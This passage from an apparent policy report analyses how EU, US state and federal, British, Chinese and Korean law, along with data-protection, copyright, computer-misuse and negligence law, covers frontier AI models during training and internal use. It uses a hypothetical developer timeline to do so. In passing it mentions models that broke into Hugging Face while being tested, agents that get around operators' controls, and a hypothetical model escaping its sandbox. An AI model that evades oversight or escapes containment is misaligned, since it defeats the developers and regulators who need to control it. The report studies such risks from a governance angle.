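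If the developer settled the size of the run on 1 January, it must notify the Commission by 15 January. In practice it would have reserved the chips months earlier, so the deadline could pass before pre-training even begins. The later dates depend on whether internal use counts as placing the model on the market:

| Date | If only release counts | If internal use also counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January | Risk assessment and security duties begin | The same |
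| 15 January | Last day to notify the Commission | The same |
| 4 May | No deadline | Outside evaluators should have access by now |
| 1 June | Staff start using the model; no Model Report due | Staff start using the model; Model Report due |
| 3 November | Outside evaluators should have access by now | No new deadline |
| 1 December | Release; Model Report due | Release; developer updates the report if the model has changed materially |

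The disagreement about internal use therefore makes a six-month difference. If only release counts, the developer can let its own staff use the model for five months before showing it to outside evaluators and still follow the Code's recommendation on access.

The AI Office could receive incident reports sooner. If thieves copied the half-trained weights on 15 February and the developer noticed that day, it would have to report the theft by 20 February. A lawyer who thinks the Act doesn't apply before release would dispute this reporting duty too.

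The AI Office learns from the notification that a particular model exists, which it couldn't learn from a register of companies. But the notification covers only models that companies intend to sell in the EU.

The three tests give these results for the example model at each stage:

| Stage | Does the developer have a duty? | What does the AI Office see? | Can it stop the work? |
|---|---|---|---|
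| Data collection | No safety duty, since the lifecycle hasn't begun | Nothing automatically | No |
| Pre-training | Yes: notification, risk assessment, security and incident reports | The notification, the company's general framework and any incident reports | No explicit power to halt a run |
| Post-training | Yes, the same continuing duties | Incident reports and answers to its questions | No explicit power to halt a run |
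| Evaluation | Yes, including outside evaluation in most cases | Usually no results until the Model Report | No explicit power, and the Commission says it won't enforce the rules during testing |
| Internal use | Yes for a model on its way to market, but the Model Report is in dispute | The Model Report on the broad reading, little on the narrow one | Possibly, if internal use counts as placing on the market |
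| Release | Yes, all duties | The Model Report and technical documents on request | Yes: it can order a recall |

The AI Office could still influence training indirectly. It can threaten a fine, and the Commission expects companies to cooperate informally while they train a model. The Commission's guidelines also say that companies that haven't signed the Code may be asked for access to evaluate their models at any point in the lifecycle. But it is unclear whether the Act allows such a request during pre-training, and a company that wanted to refuse could cite Article 2(8).

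European law covers the developer's second version, which only its own staff ever use, more fully than one might expect of a law based on release. Under the Commission's guidelines, what a developer does with a model after the large pre-training run is part of the same model's lifecycle (Clifford Chance, 2025). The staff version comes from the same run as the version on sale, so the duties that cover one should cover the other. The Code also requires the Model Report to describe versions that the company uses as well as those it sells, including any differences in their risks and safeguards. The AI Office should therefore learn about the staff version by 1 December, when employees could already have been using it for six months.

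This protection disappears if the staff version comes from its own pre-training run and the developer never intends to sell it, because no related model reaches the market. The developer then owes a notification, a Model Report and the other duties only if internal use counts as placing the model on the market. Otherwise the Act requires none of them, however powerful the model is. A separate run of this size is so expensive that few companies would pay for one just to avoid a report, but they might well pay for one to build a model that speeds up their own research.

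## What do American state laws require before release?

California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws that impose duties on the largest developers before they release a model. The duties apply whether or not the developer plans to sell the model, so these laws cover models used only internally more clearly than the EU's AI Act does. But the laws mostly require a company to describe its own safety practices and follow them, and none gives an official the power to stop a training run.

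California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the AGORA database of AI laws has its text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315 and became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The audits start in 2028. New York and Illinois copied much of SB 53 word for word, but a few of the differences matter before release.

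### Who the laws cover, and from when

The California and New York laws can cover a company as soon as it starts a training run. Both define a frontier developer as someone who has trained, or "initiated the training of", a model above 10^26 FLOP, and both count computation that the developer "intends to use". A company that plans a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP is therefore a frontier developer from the first day of training. The Illinois definition leaves out the words about intention, so a company there could more easily argue that coverage begins only when the run passes the threshold.

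The compute total includes post-training. Suppose a company spends 8 × 10^25 FLOP on pre-training and another 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. Neither figure reaches the threshold alone, but their sum, 1.1 × 10^26, does.

The definition of the model is less helpful. A frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 FLOP, which, read literally, excludes a model still below that figure. The example model has used about 9.7 × 10^25 FLOP by the end of 29 January. If someone copied the weights that night, the developer could argue that the thief hadn't taken a frontier model. A court might well reject this argument, because it would give the words about starting a run little effect.

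Most of the duties before release fall only on a "large frontier developer", defined as one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A new company with billions of dollars from investors but little revenue can train a model of any size without publishing a safety framework or telling a state about internal use. It must still report critical safety incidents, most of which involve actual harm, and must not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the main penalty clauses in all three laws mention only large frontier developers, so they set no fine for a smaller company that breaks these rules.

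New York's original law might have covered such a company because it defined large developers by computation. The 2026 amendment replaced that test with California's revenue threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

RAISE applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. SB 53 has no equivalent clause.

### What counts as deployment

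Under these laws, a developer "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. A company's own employees aren't third parties, so internal use is never deployment. The definition also excludes access given to a third party mainly to develop or evaluate the model, and Illinois excludes access given mainly for research as well. A developer can therefore send an unreleased model to outside testers without deploying it.

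A limited release usually does count. Anthropic's partners, for example, got Mythos Preview for security work, which looks like use and not evaluation.

A large developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a model. The report summarises the developer's risk assessments, their results and the role of any outside evaluators. If the developer never deploys the model, it does not have to publish the report.

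### The safety framework

The main duty before release is to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document on how the company manages catastrophic risk. The laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The risk can come from developing or storing a model as well as from using or deploying it, so a framework has to cover training in some form.

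SB 53 lists ten topics for the framework. Several concern work inside the company:

- the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and the precautions the company then takes
- the review of those precautions before the company deploys a model or uses it "extensively internally"
- security measures that protect unreleased weights from theft or tampering by insiders and outsiders
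- the use of outside assessors
- risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight

The item on unreleased weights applies most clearly during training, when there is no finished model to assess but the weights can already be stolen. It does not set a level of security, so a Californian framework only has to describe the company's practices. Under the EU's Code of Practice, signatories must at least plan for criminals and insiders.

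The other items work the same way. SB 53 requires a company to describe how it "approaches" using third parties to assess risk, and a company could arguably satisfy that by saying it rarely uses them. New York requires slightly more. A company's framework must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, according to the text on the New York State Senate website.

A company can also change its framework during a training run. If the change is material, the company must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The laws don't require the new version to be as strict as the old one, and no one has to approve it. The company can redact the public version to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security if it keeps the full text for five years.

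### When is internal use "extensive"?

None of the three laws defines "extensively". The word could refer to how many employees use a model, how many hours they spend with it, how much computing power it consumes or which systems it can reach, and these measures can give opposite answers. For example, if 3,000 of a developer's 4,000 employees used a new model to summarise documents, its use would look extensive by headcount. It would probably be more dangerous for just 20 engineers to let the model edit training code and launch experiments, because it could then affect its own successor.

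Companies can decide in their frameworks when internal use of a model requires a review, and an official who disagreed would have no statutory definition to rely on. A careful company might review every model before any employee uses it outside testing, while another might wait until most of its staff depend on the model.

The framework must describe a review that forms part of "the decision" to use a model extensively, but Kwon and Casper argue that staff may adopt an internal model gradually, with no single moment of deployment. If 10 engineers use it in June, 100 in July and 1,000 in September, the company may never have made a decision that would require the review.

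The separate item on managing risks from internal use doesn't contain the word "extensively", so a framework must cover limited internal use as well. This narrows the gap, but a company can still postpone the specific check until just before wider use begins.

Carnegie Endowment (2025) read the law more strictly. It said that before a company deploys a model or uses it extensively, the framework must explain what assessments and precautions are in place and why the company thinks they are adequate. The text of SB 53 supports a weaker duty. The framework must describe in general how the company carries out such reviews, and details about a particular model are required only in the transparency report at deployment.

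### The confidential summaries

Large developers must also send each state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. In California, a company can set another "reasonable" schedule by writing to the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the summaries. In New York and Illinois, the state agency must agree to any change in schedule.

The duty to summarise applies to assessments that the company has carried out, so a company that completed none in a given quarter could argue that it had nothing to summarise. Its framework would have to explain how it assesses internal use, but SB 53 doesn't set how often it must make those assessments.

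The laws also do not define internal use. The term plainly covers engineers writing code with an unreleased model, but less clearly covers a safety test in a sandbox, which a company could classify as development. The models that broke into Hugging Face were being tested at the time, so a narrow definition could keep that kind of activity out of the summaries.

California's Office of Emergency Services must restrict the summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. Lawmakers wrote in SB 53 that this secrecy was needed because the summaries might contain information that could threaten public safety. The concern is sensible, since an honest summary might describe exactly how a model got past the company's controls.

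But SB 53 also makes it hard for the summaries to reach anyone who could act on them. The law lets the office and the Attorney General pass incident reports and certain employee reports to the governor, legislators, the federal government and other state agencies, but that clause doesn't mention the summaries. The office's annual public report, first due on 1 January 2027, covers incidents and not summaries. The office might still find a lawful way to share a summary in an emergency, but the law doesn't clearly permit this.

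New York fixed part of this. Its office, which sits within the Department of Financial Services, may send summaries to other government bodies and must consider sending them to the state's Attorney General. The office can also include in its annual report any information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. Illinois allows the same in its annual report, but neither its clause on passing documents to other agencies nor California's mentions the summaries.

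According to a California Assembly committee analysis, late amendments to SB 53 removed internal-use risk assessments from the public disclosure rules and replaced them with confidential summaries. They also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributed the weakening of the law to lobbying by the technology industry.

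### Why no law sets a minimum standard

The three laws specify which topics a company's framework must cover but let the company decide the content. A framework that allowed a high risk of losing control of a model could satisfy the laws if it covered every topic and the company followed it.

Part of the reason is technical. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, that lawmakers may lock in practices that don't work if they write detailed rules too early, but leave society exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later rules, and in the meantime it relies on the companies, which have most of the expertise. A fixed security standard from early 2025 might have been a poor fit for the agents that companies were testing in 2026.

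Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a tougher bill in 2024. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported that he revived parts of it in an order two years later, after a series of incidents with AI models. His recommendations of 18 November 2026, which are not law, would let the state set baseline standards and require independent testing during training, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

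SB 53 lets the state penalise a company for breaking a rule the company has published. Defenders of the law reasonably cite this against the charge that companies merely write their own rules. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that transparency alone is insufficient, but it grants that the law holds developers legally accountable to their own commitments.

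This matters during training. Suppose the developer in the example promises in its framework that nobody can copy weights without approval from two managers, and in February an engineer copies them to an unprotected computer without any approval. Before SB 53, the company would have broken only a voluntary promise. Now the Attorney General can sue it, even if nobody steals the weights or releases the model. A materially false statement about following the framework is a separate violation.

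The penalties are small, however. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which is less than five hours' revenue for a developer that takes in $2 billion a year. New York and Illinois allow up to the same amount for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. SB 53 doesn't specify how to count violations, so a court might treat a long failure to comply as many separate violations and reach a much larger total.

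The rule also gives companies that want to avoid fines a reason to make vague commitments. A precise commitment, such as requiring two approvals for every copy, is easier to break than a commitment to take "appropriate measures," and a breach is easier to prove in court. Companies still have other reasons to be specific, including pressure from customers and their own staff.

Enforcement of SB 53 depends on someone outside the company learning of a breach, for example from an employee's report or a summary. The law does not give the state a right to enter a company's offices, test an unreleased model or inspect the results behind a summary.

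### The Illinois audits

From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require each large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor will check compliance with the part of the law that covers the framework and the internal-use summaries. An outsider will therefore have a legal right to check what a company does with models it hasn't released.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives auditors access to all materials they reasonably need, including unredacted documents. A developer can require them to work on its premises and forbid them from taking notes away. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the findings. The auditor must describe any material departures from the law's requirements and assess the developer's internal controls in detail.

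In the example of the copied weights, an auditor could find that the two approvals were missing. If the framework had required no approvals, the auditor would have no violation to find. The audit tests whether a company keeps its promises but doesn't set a standard for how demanding those promises should be.

The state will learn less than the auditor. Companies must publish a redacted copy of the report and send it to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and the Attorney General. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the company may still redact it. An annual audit may also come too late for a particular model, since the example model is released eleven months after pre-training starts.

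The record-keeping rule is also written for released models. Developers must retain the full audit report for as long as a model "is deployed plus 5 years", which sets no obvious retention period for a model that only staff ever use.

### Permission to develop

New York and Illinois have a rule that resembles a licence. From January 2027, a large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in either state without a current disclosure statement on file. The word "develop" extends the rule to training.

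The statement mainly identifies the company, its offices, its major owners and the people officials should contact, and doesn't have to list its models or planned training runs. The agencies have no stated power to reject a complete statement because they think a run is dangerous, so filing one is more like registering a company than getting a permit for a drug trial or reactor. The fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid fees. A developer that failed to file throughout the example's 90 days of pre-training would owe $90,000 plus those fees.

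New York's version could become more useful because its office can write rules requiring additional reporting if it finds that they would improve safety and transparency. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparably broad power to add reporting duties. New York's office could try to require notice of large training runs or details of each internal model, though a company might object that such a rule went beyond the statute.

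### How California runs its law

California made its Office of Emergency Services responsible for receiving reports. In early 2026, the office offered contact details for reports but had not yet released an official reporting system, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead*, a guide for company lawyers.

A second agency, the Department of Technology, must review the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. It must consider whether companies could know before training that the law covers them, and whether outsiders could verify that coverage. These are the right questions for internal models, since the state can't observe a training run. But the department can only recommend that the Legislature change the definitions.

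In the Carnegie report, Singer and colleagues conclude that early decisions about which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports will shape how California manages AI risk for years. They recommend that the state build up its capacity for evaluation and assessment, ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They call SB 53 a critical first step and say that others should follow.

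They also describe the law as letting government bodies verify what companies claim. That is generous for unreleased models, and their own recommendation to strengthen evaluation suggests that much of that checking has yet to happen. One writer has since moved to the Office of Emergency Services, so the report may influence how officials apply the law. But another writer now works at Anthropic and a member of the advisory group works at OpenAI, and the law regulates both companies.

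### Do California's new audit laws reach training?

In September 2026, Newsom signed two more laws, SB 813 and AB 1405. Neither appears to require a developer to have a model audited, during training or at any other stage, despite the headline of CBS News' report, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. CBS News reported that the laws were designed to keep AI companies from being solely responsible for evaluating their own technology.

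SB 813 creates a system for designating expert auditors, called independent verification organisations. A state agency must set the application requirements and criteria by January 2028. The law doesn't require anyone to hire one of these organisations as a condition of developing or operating a model (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The minimum criteria for choosing them also refer to a system or model "in operation", which could include a model in internal use but is an odd way to describe one in pre-training.

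Developers may still choose an audit. If someone later sues over harm from a model, SB 813 makes an audit under a recognised standard relevant but not conclusive evidence. A company that expects lawsuits might want that evidence before it deploys a powerful model on its own systems.

AB 1405 regulates the auditors. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), it requires a public register of auditors by January 2029 and sets rules on their independence. From that date, only registered auditors may carry out the audits the law covers. This should make audits more trustworthy, and the two laws could give California qualified people to carry out checks during training if it later makes them compulsory.

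### The example model under state law

Suppose again that the developer starts its run on 1 January 2027. It had $2 billion in revenue the previous year, so it is a large frontier developer. SB 53 covers it because it has staff in California, and RAISE applies if its New York staff help develop the model or use it. It has no staff in Illinois, so that state's registration rule may not affect it until it has customers there. The Illinois framework and audit duties don't start until 2028.

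| Date in 2027 | What happens | What state law requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January | Pre-training begins | A published framework; a disclosure statement in New York |
| 30 January | The run reaches 10^26 FLOP | No notice to any state |
| April and May | Post-training and evaluation | Compliance with the company's own framework |
| 1 June | Internal use begins | A review under the framework, if the use is extensive |
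| 30 June | The quarter ends | A summary of any completed assessment of internal-use risk |
| 1 December | Release | A public transparency report |

If the company had finished an assessment by 30 June, the states could receive their first information about this model that day, 29 days after staff began to use it. If it finished one in July, the summary would be due on 30 September, after 121 days of use. If the company had told California that it would report once a year, at the end of December, and that schedule counted as reasonable, the summary would arrive a month after the model's public release.

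The three tests give these results:

| Stage | Does the developer have a duty? | What do the states see? | Can they stop the work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | No duty specific to this stage | Nothing about the model | No |
| Pre-training | Yes: the framework, including security for weights, and registration in New York | The public framework and the company's identity, but no notice of the run | No |
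| Post-training | Yes, the same duties | The same | No |
| Evaluation | Yes, whatever tests the framework promises | No results until a summary or the transparency report | No |
| Internal use | Yes: risk management, summaries, and a review before extensive use | Confidential summaries, possibly months late | No |
| Release | Yes: the transparency report | Published summaries of the risk assessments | No power to block or recall the model |

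From pre-training onwards, the developer must also report critical safety incidents, and the Attorney General can seek a fine if the developer breaks its own framework, but neither the report nor the fine would stop the training run.

State law is strongest for the second version of the model, which only the developer's own staff use. The framework and the summaries cover it from the start, even if it came from a separate training run and the company never meant to sell it. In Europe, whether the AI Act applies to that model depends on a disputed reading of a recital. But the European Commission would receive a notice about each large model bound for the EU market, while California could learn that a particular internal model exists only if the company chose to name it in a summary.

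## Do national governments or older laws cover training?

Outside the EU, national governments mostly rely on AI companies to volunteer information about models they haven't released. The US federal government required developers to report large training runs in advance, but that requirement ended in January 2025. Some older laws, written for other purposes, are stricter. For example, European data-protection law lets a regulator order a company to stop training on personal data.

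### The American duty to report training runs

President Joe Biden created the duty with Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023). Presidents use executive orders to direct government agencies, but they need authority from Congress to impose duties on companies. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government collect information from industry for national defence.

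Under the order, the Secretary of Commerce had to require reports from any company developing or intending to develop a "dual-use foundation model", meaning a model with broad abilities that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Companies had to report current and planned training, their defences against attack, who held the weights and how the model performed in safety tests. The duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, the threshold California later adopted, or more than 10^23 FLOP if trained mainly on biological sequence data.

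Anyone with a very large cluster of AI chips also had to report its location and computing power. This could have eased the problem Kwon and Casper describe, that a regulator has to know about a model before it can ask about it. Even if a developer hid a training run, it would struggle to hide the data centre, and officials could ask the owner what the chips were being used for.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent companies a mandatory survey in January 2024 and proposed a permanent rule that September, in the Federal Register (2024). Companies would have had to notify the bureau every quarter of any training run above 10^26 FLOP, including runs planned for the next six months, and then answer the bureau's questions within 30 days. The proposed rule defined training broadly enough to include reinforcement learning. The bureau expected the rule to cover no more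 than 15 companies and compliance to take them about 5,000 hours a year in total.

If this rule had applied to the example run, which starts on 1 January 2027, the notice due on 15 July 2026 would have covered plans up to 15 January. The government could therefore have learned of the run 170 days before it began. 15 July is six months before the last day for notifying the European Commission, and California requires no notice. The American duty also didn't depend on release, so it would have covered a model that the developer kept for its own staff.

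The reporting requirement gave officials no power to stop a training run. Because of its legal basis, the bureau justified the reports mainly by the needs of defence suppliers, who might build these models into their products and had to know whether they were reliable and secure. The bureau's questions would have covered self-replicating models, but the needs of defence suppliers are an indirect reason to ask about them.

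President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (recorded in a note in the U.S. Code), and the bureau never finalised the rule. Congress had never voted on the duty, so the president could end it alone. A later president could restore it the same way, as long as Congress keeps renewing the relevant powers in the Defense Production Act.

### What the federal government does now

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on developing AI (Slaughter and May, *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight*, 2026). Members of Congress have proposed several, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Representative Lori Trahan was reworking one of the main bills. For now, the government's role before release depends on agreements with companies.

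The most important federal text is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It directs agencies to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models", which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) identifies with a classified test of hacking ability. A developer can ask whether a model still under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners.

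The order expressly rules out a compulsory licence for developing or releasing models. It also covers only the danger from hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking wouldn't qualify.

According to Slaughter and May, an earlier draft allowed 90 days of access, and officials shortened the period after industry objected. In the example, the government's 30 days would begin on 1 November, when staff would already have used the model for five months. The developer could offer the government earlier access but has no duty to do so.

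Outsiders can't check how the system works. Officials finalised the framework in August (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*) but hadn't published it a month later (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered. Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing a hacking test would show companies and criminals what the government looks for. Tech Policy Press suggested a compromise in which the tests stay classified but officials publish a threshold of computation or ability, so that developers know whether they are under review.

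The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for lawmakers, identifies three weaknesses of a voluntary scheme. Major developers may decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, and the review may be too short to find the risks. The briefing adds that a government store of sensitive details about models could attract attackers.

Critics disagree about how voluntary the scheme is. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it voluntary "in name only". Just Security argues that the administration couldn't lawfully impose a licence unless Congress had already given it the power or passed a new law, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. Both could be right, because a company may feel unable to refuse a request even if no court would enforce it.

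In June 2026, the US government used an export-control directive to make Anthropic suspend foreign nationals' access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't verify users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone on 12 June. According to Slaughter and May, more than 100 approved American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 two weeks later, and the government lifted its restrictions four days after that.

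This power worked because Anthropic had customers to lose, so it is a weaker threat to a company that keeps its model in-house. Export rules might still reach some internal use, because American law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign employee as an export. But it is doubtful that the rules cover models at all. An essay in the Harvard Law Review questions the legal basis for the directive and notes that in May 2025 the government dropped a rule that would have created a control category for model weights.

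### Federal testing and the White House Accord

The government's main technical testers work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Developers let them test models before release under voluntary agreements, and the tests focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic signed first, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026 (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026).

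Officials can learn much more about a model from these tests than from any report to California. But the Congressional Research Service points out that the early agreements didn't require public results or include every frontier developer. CAISI can't demand a model or delay its release, and it normally sees a model at the evaluation stage, long after pre-training has ended.

In October 2026, the centre, by then renamed CAISSI to include "Super Intelligence", published guidance that does cover training. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten voluntary practices for cases in which an AI agent gets around its operator's controls during training or evaluation. They include watching for unexpected activity, shutting it down, confirming that the agent is contained before it resumes work, and notifying the government. These would be useful rules for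 near misses if companies had to follow them.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence covers training too. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the document, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes as a single page. The companies agreed to monitor models during training and deployment for dangers such as hacking and biological threats. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks the company's controls, and an independent committee of the board reviews the audits and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

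Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the Accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. Trump called the Accord "morally binding". Its auditors depend on the access the company grants them, whereas the Illinois auditors will have a legal right to see documents starting in 2028.

According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), officials and the companies agreed in December that the companies would form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026, and set minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors may therefore start work before they have standards to audit against. Even if the developer in the example had signed the Accord, the standards would not have been due until the day after its run passed 10^26 FLOP.

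### Britain

Britain's AI Security Institute has expert testers, but no law makes developers use them. The institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is part of the government's science and technology department and has no statutory power to demand a model, enter a company or stop a training run. Developers give it access by agreement. In 2024, for example, it worked with its American counterpart to test OpenAI's o1 and a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release.

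In the King's Speech of July 2024, the UK government promised to seek legislation for developers of the most powerful AI models, but it has not introduced a frontier AI bill. British testers can learn about dangerous abilities before the public does, but without such a law they depend on staying on good terms with the companies they examine. A developer that disliked their findings could refuse to share its next model.

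### China

China's main rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, have been in force since August 2023 and apply to services for the public. Article 2 excludes companies and research bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in China. The rules therefore do not cover a model that a Chinese developer trains and uses only internally. The EU's AI Act excludes such models less clearly.

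The rules do affect training if the developer offers a public service. Article 7 requires providers to use lawful sources of data for pre-training and later training, respect intellectual property, and get consent to use personal information where the law requires it. If a service could influence public opinion, Article 17 requires a security assessment and registration of its algorithm. Inspectors can also ask a provider to explain the source, size and type of its training data and how people labelled it.

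Under more detailed technical requirements from 2024, a provider should reject a data source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful, which includes political content the state forbids. A developer can't easily fix its training data just before launch, so it has to consider these rules when it collects the data. But the requirements mostly concern a model's output to the public, and would do little to stop an agent from escaping during a test.

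Separate rules on research ethics come closer to requiring approval before training. Under trial measures in force since December 2023, organisations whose AI research touches on sensitive areas must set up an ethics committee, which reviews projects before they start. Some projects, including the development of algorithmic models that can mobilise public opinion, also need a second review by outside experts. This could include large language models. However, the rules don't mention a compute threshold, and the organisation's own committee carries out the first review.

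### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, imposes a binding safety duty based on training compute. Article 32 covers systems trained with more computation than a threshold set by decree, currently 10^26 FLOP. The decree also adds conditions about how advanced and risky the system is. Companies must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's lifecycle, monitor safety incidents, and send the results of this work to the science ministry.

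But the Act defines an AI developer as someone who develops AI and provides it, which seems to exclude a company that never offers its model to anyone else. As in Europe, the duty covers the whole lifecycle, yet the ministry may have no clear authority over the model until the company provides it. The Act also refers to the computation that training "used", so it is unclear whether it covers unfinished runs, as with California's definition of a frontier model.

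The ministry can investigate suspected violations and order a company to stop or correct them. A company that ignores an order faces a fine of up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000). The government has promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines. This enforcement is unlikely to affect a foreign developer with no customers in Korea.

### Data protection

General laws apply to AI companies whether or not lawmakers had AI in mind. Most of them create liability, so somebody can sue or prosecute a company after it has done something wrong. Oversight, by contrast, lets an outsider examine the work and intervene earlier. Data-protection law is the main exception among general laws, because its regulators can act before anyone has suffered a loss. Liability can make companies more careful in advance, but only if they expect a victim to discover the harm and prove its cause.

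The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies whenever a company processes personal data, including when it collects web pages and trains a model on them. The company needs a legal basis for doing so. If the processing is likely to create a high risk to people, the company must assess the effects first. If it can't reduce that risk, it must consult the regulator before it starts, and the regulator normally has eight weeks to respond.

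Article 58 of the GDPR lets regulators demand information, enter premises and ban data processing, temporarily or permanently. In August 2024, Ireland's Data Protection Commission went to court over X's use of Europeans' public posts to train its model Grok. X agreed within days to suspend the practice and later made the commitment permanent. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, has since advised that a regulator could order a company to erase a model developed with unlawfully processed data.

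The developer in the example has staff in Dublin, so the Irish regulator could investigate if that office is involved in the training. The maximum fine for the most serious breaches is 4% of worldwide annual revenue, or $80 million for this company. That is 80 times the maximum for a single violation of California's SB 53.

However, the regulator is concerned with people's data, not how dangerous the model is. A company could respond to a ban by removing the personal data and continuing the same training run. If it trained a model that was excellent at hacking entirely on computer code and artificial text, the GDPR might barely apply. The law also covers later stages if they involve personal data, such as when staff let an internal model read customers' messages.

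### Copyright

Copyright law also applies from data collection onwards, since a developer has to copy books, articles and images to train on them. But it gives power to the owners of those works, who need to find out about the copying and bring a case.

In June 2025, a federal judge in California ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, an exception in American copyright law that allows some copying without permission. He did not extend this to the company's collection of pirated books. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 per book, and agreed to destroy the pirated files. The size of the settlement gives other developers a strong reason to check where their data comes from.

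Courts can order companies to stop infringing copyright, so they can in principle interrupt training. In practice, authors tend to sue after release, when they see a model reproduce their work. A copyright claim also depends on where the copying took place. Getty Images sued the developer Stability AI in London but dropped its claim about training because it couldn't show that the training had happened in Britain.

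In the EU, copyright holders can reserve their rights against commercial text and data mining, and the AI Act requires developers to have a policy for respecting those reservations. These rules don't address a model's abilities, so a developer with a licence for every document could still build a dangerous model.

### Computer-misuse law

Computer-misuse law applies once a model can act on other people's systems, usually during post-training, evaluation or internal use. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Executive Order 14409 directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases against anyone who uses AI to commit this crime.

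This works well against an employee who tells an unreleased model to break into a competitor's network. It is much harder to apply when a model breaks in by itself, as happened at Hugging Face. A model can't be a defendant, so prosecutors would have to show that a person or the company intended the access. Engineers who only meant to run a test in a sandbox may not have intended it. Their legal position would be worse if they noticed the intrusion and let it continue.

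The order doesn't change this requirement, because only Congress can amend the statute. Britain's Computer Misuse Act presents a similar obstacle, because it requires the offender to know that the access is unauthorised.

Victims can also sue under the American law, though they usually must have lost at least $5,000. The statute excludes claims for the negligent design of software, so a company could argue that it can't be sued under this law for building a sandbox carelessly.

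### Negligence

Negligence law doesn't require intent to harm. Suppose an engineer at the example company leaves a sandbox connected to the internet in May, and the model gets out and deletes another firm's files. The other firm would have to show that the developer owed it a duty of care and failed to take reasonable precautions, and that this failure caused the loss.

The intrusions of 2026 make it harder for a developer to claim that nobody could have foreseen such an event. A court might also compare the precautions a developer took with the developer's own safety framework and the ten federal practices. Voluntary guidance can gain some legal weight this way, because a company that ignored it would have to explain why.

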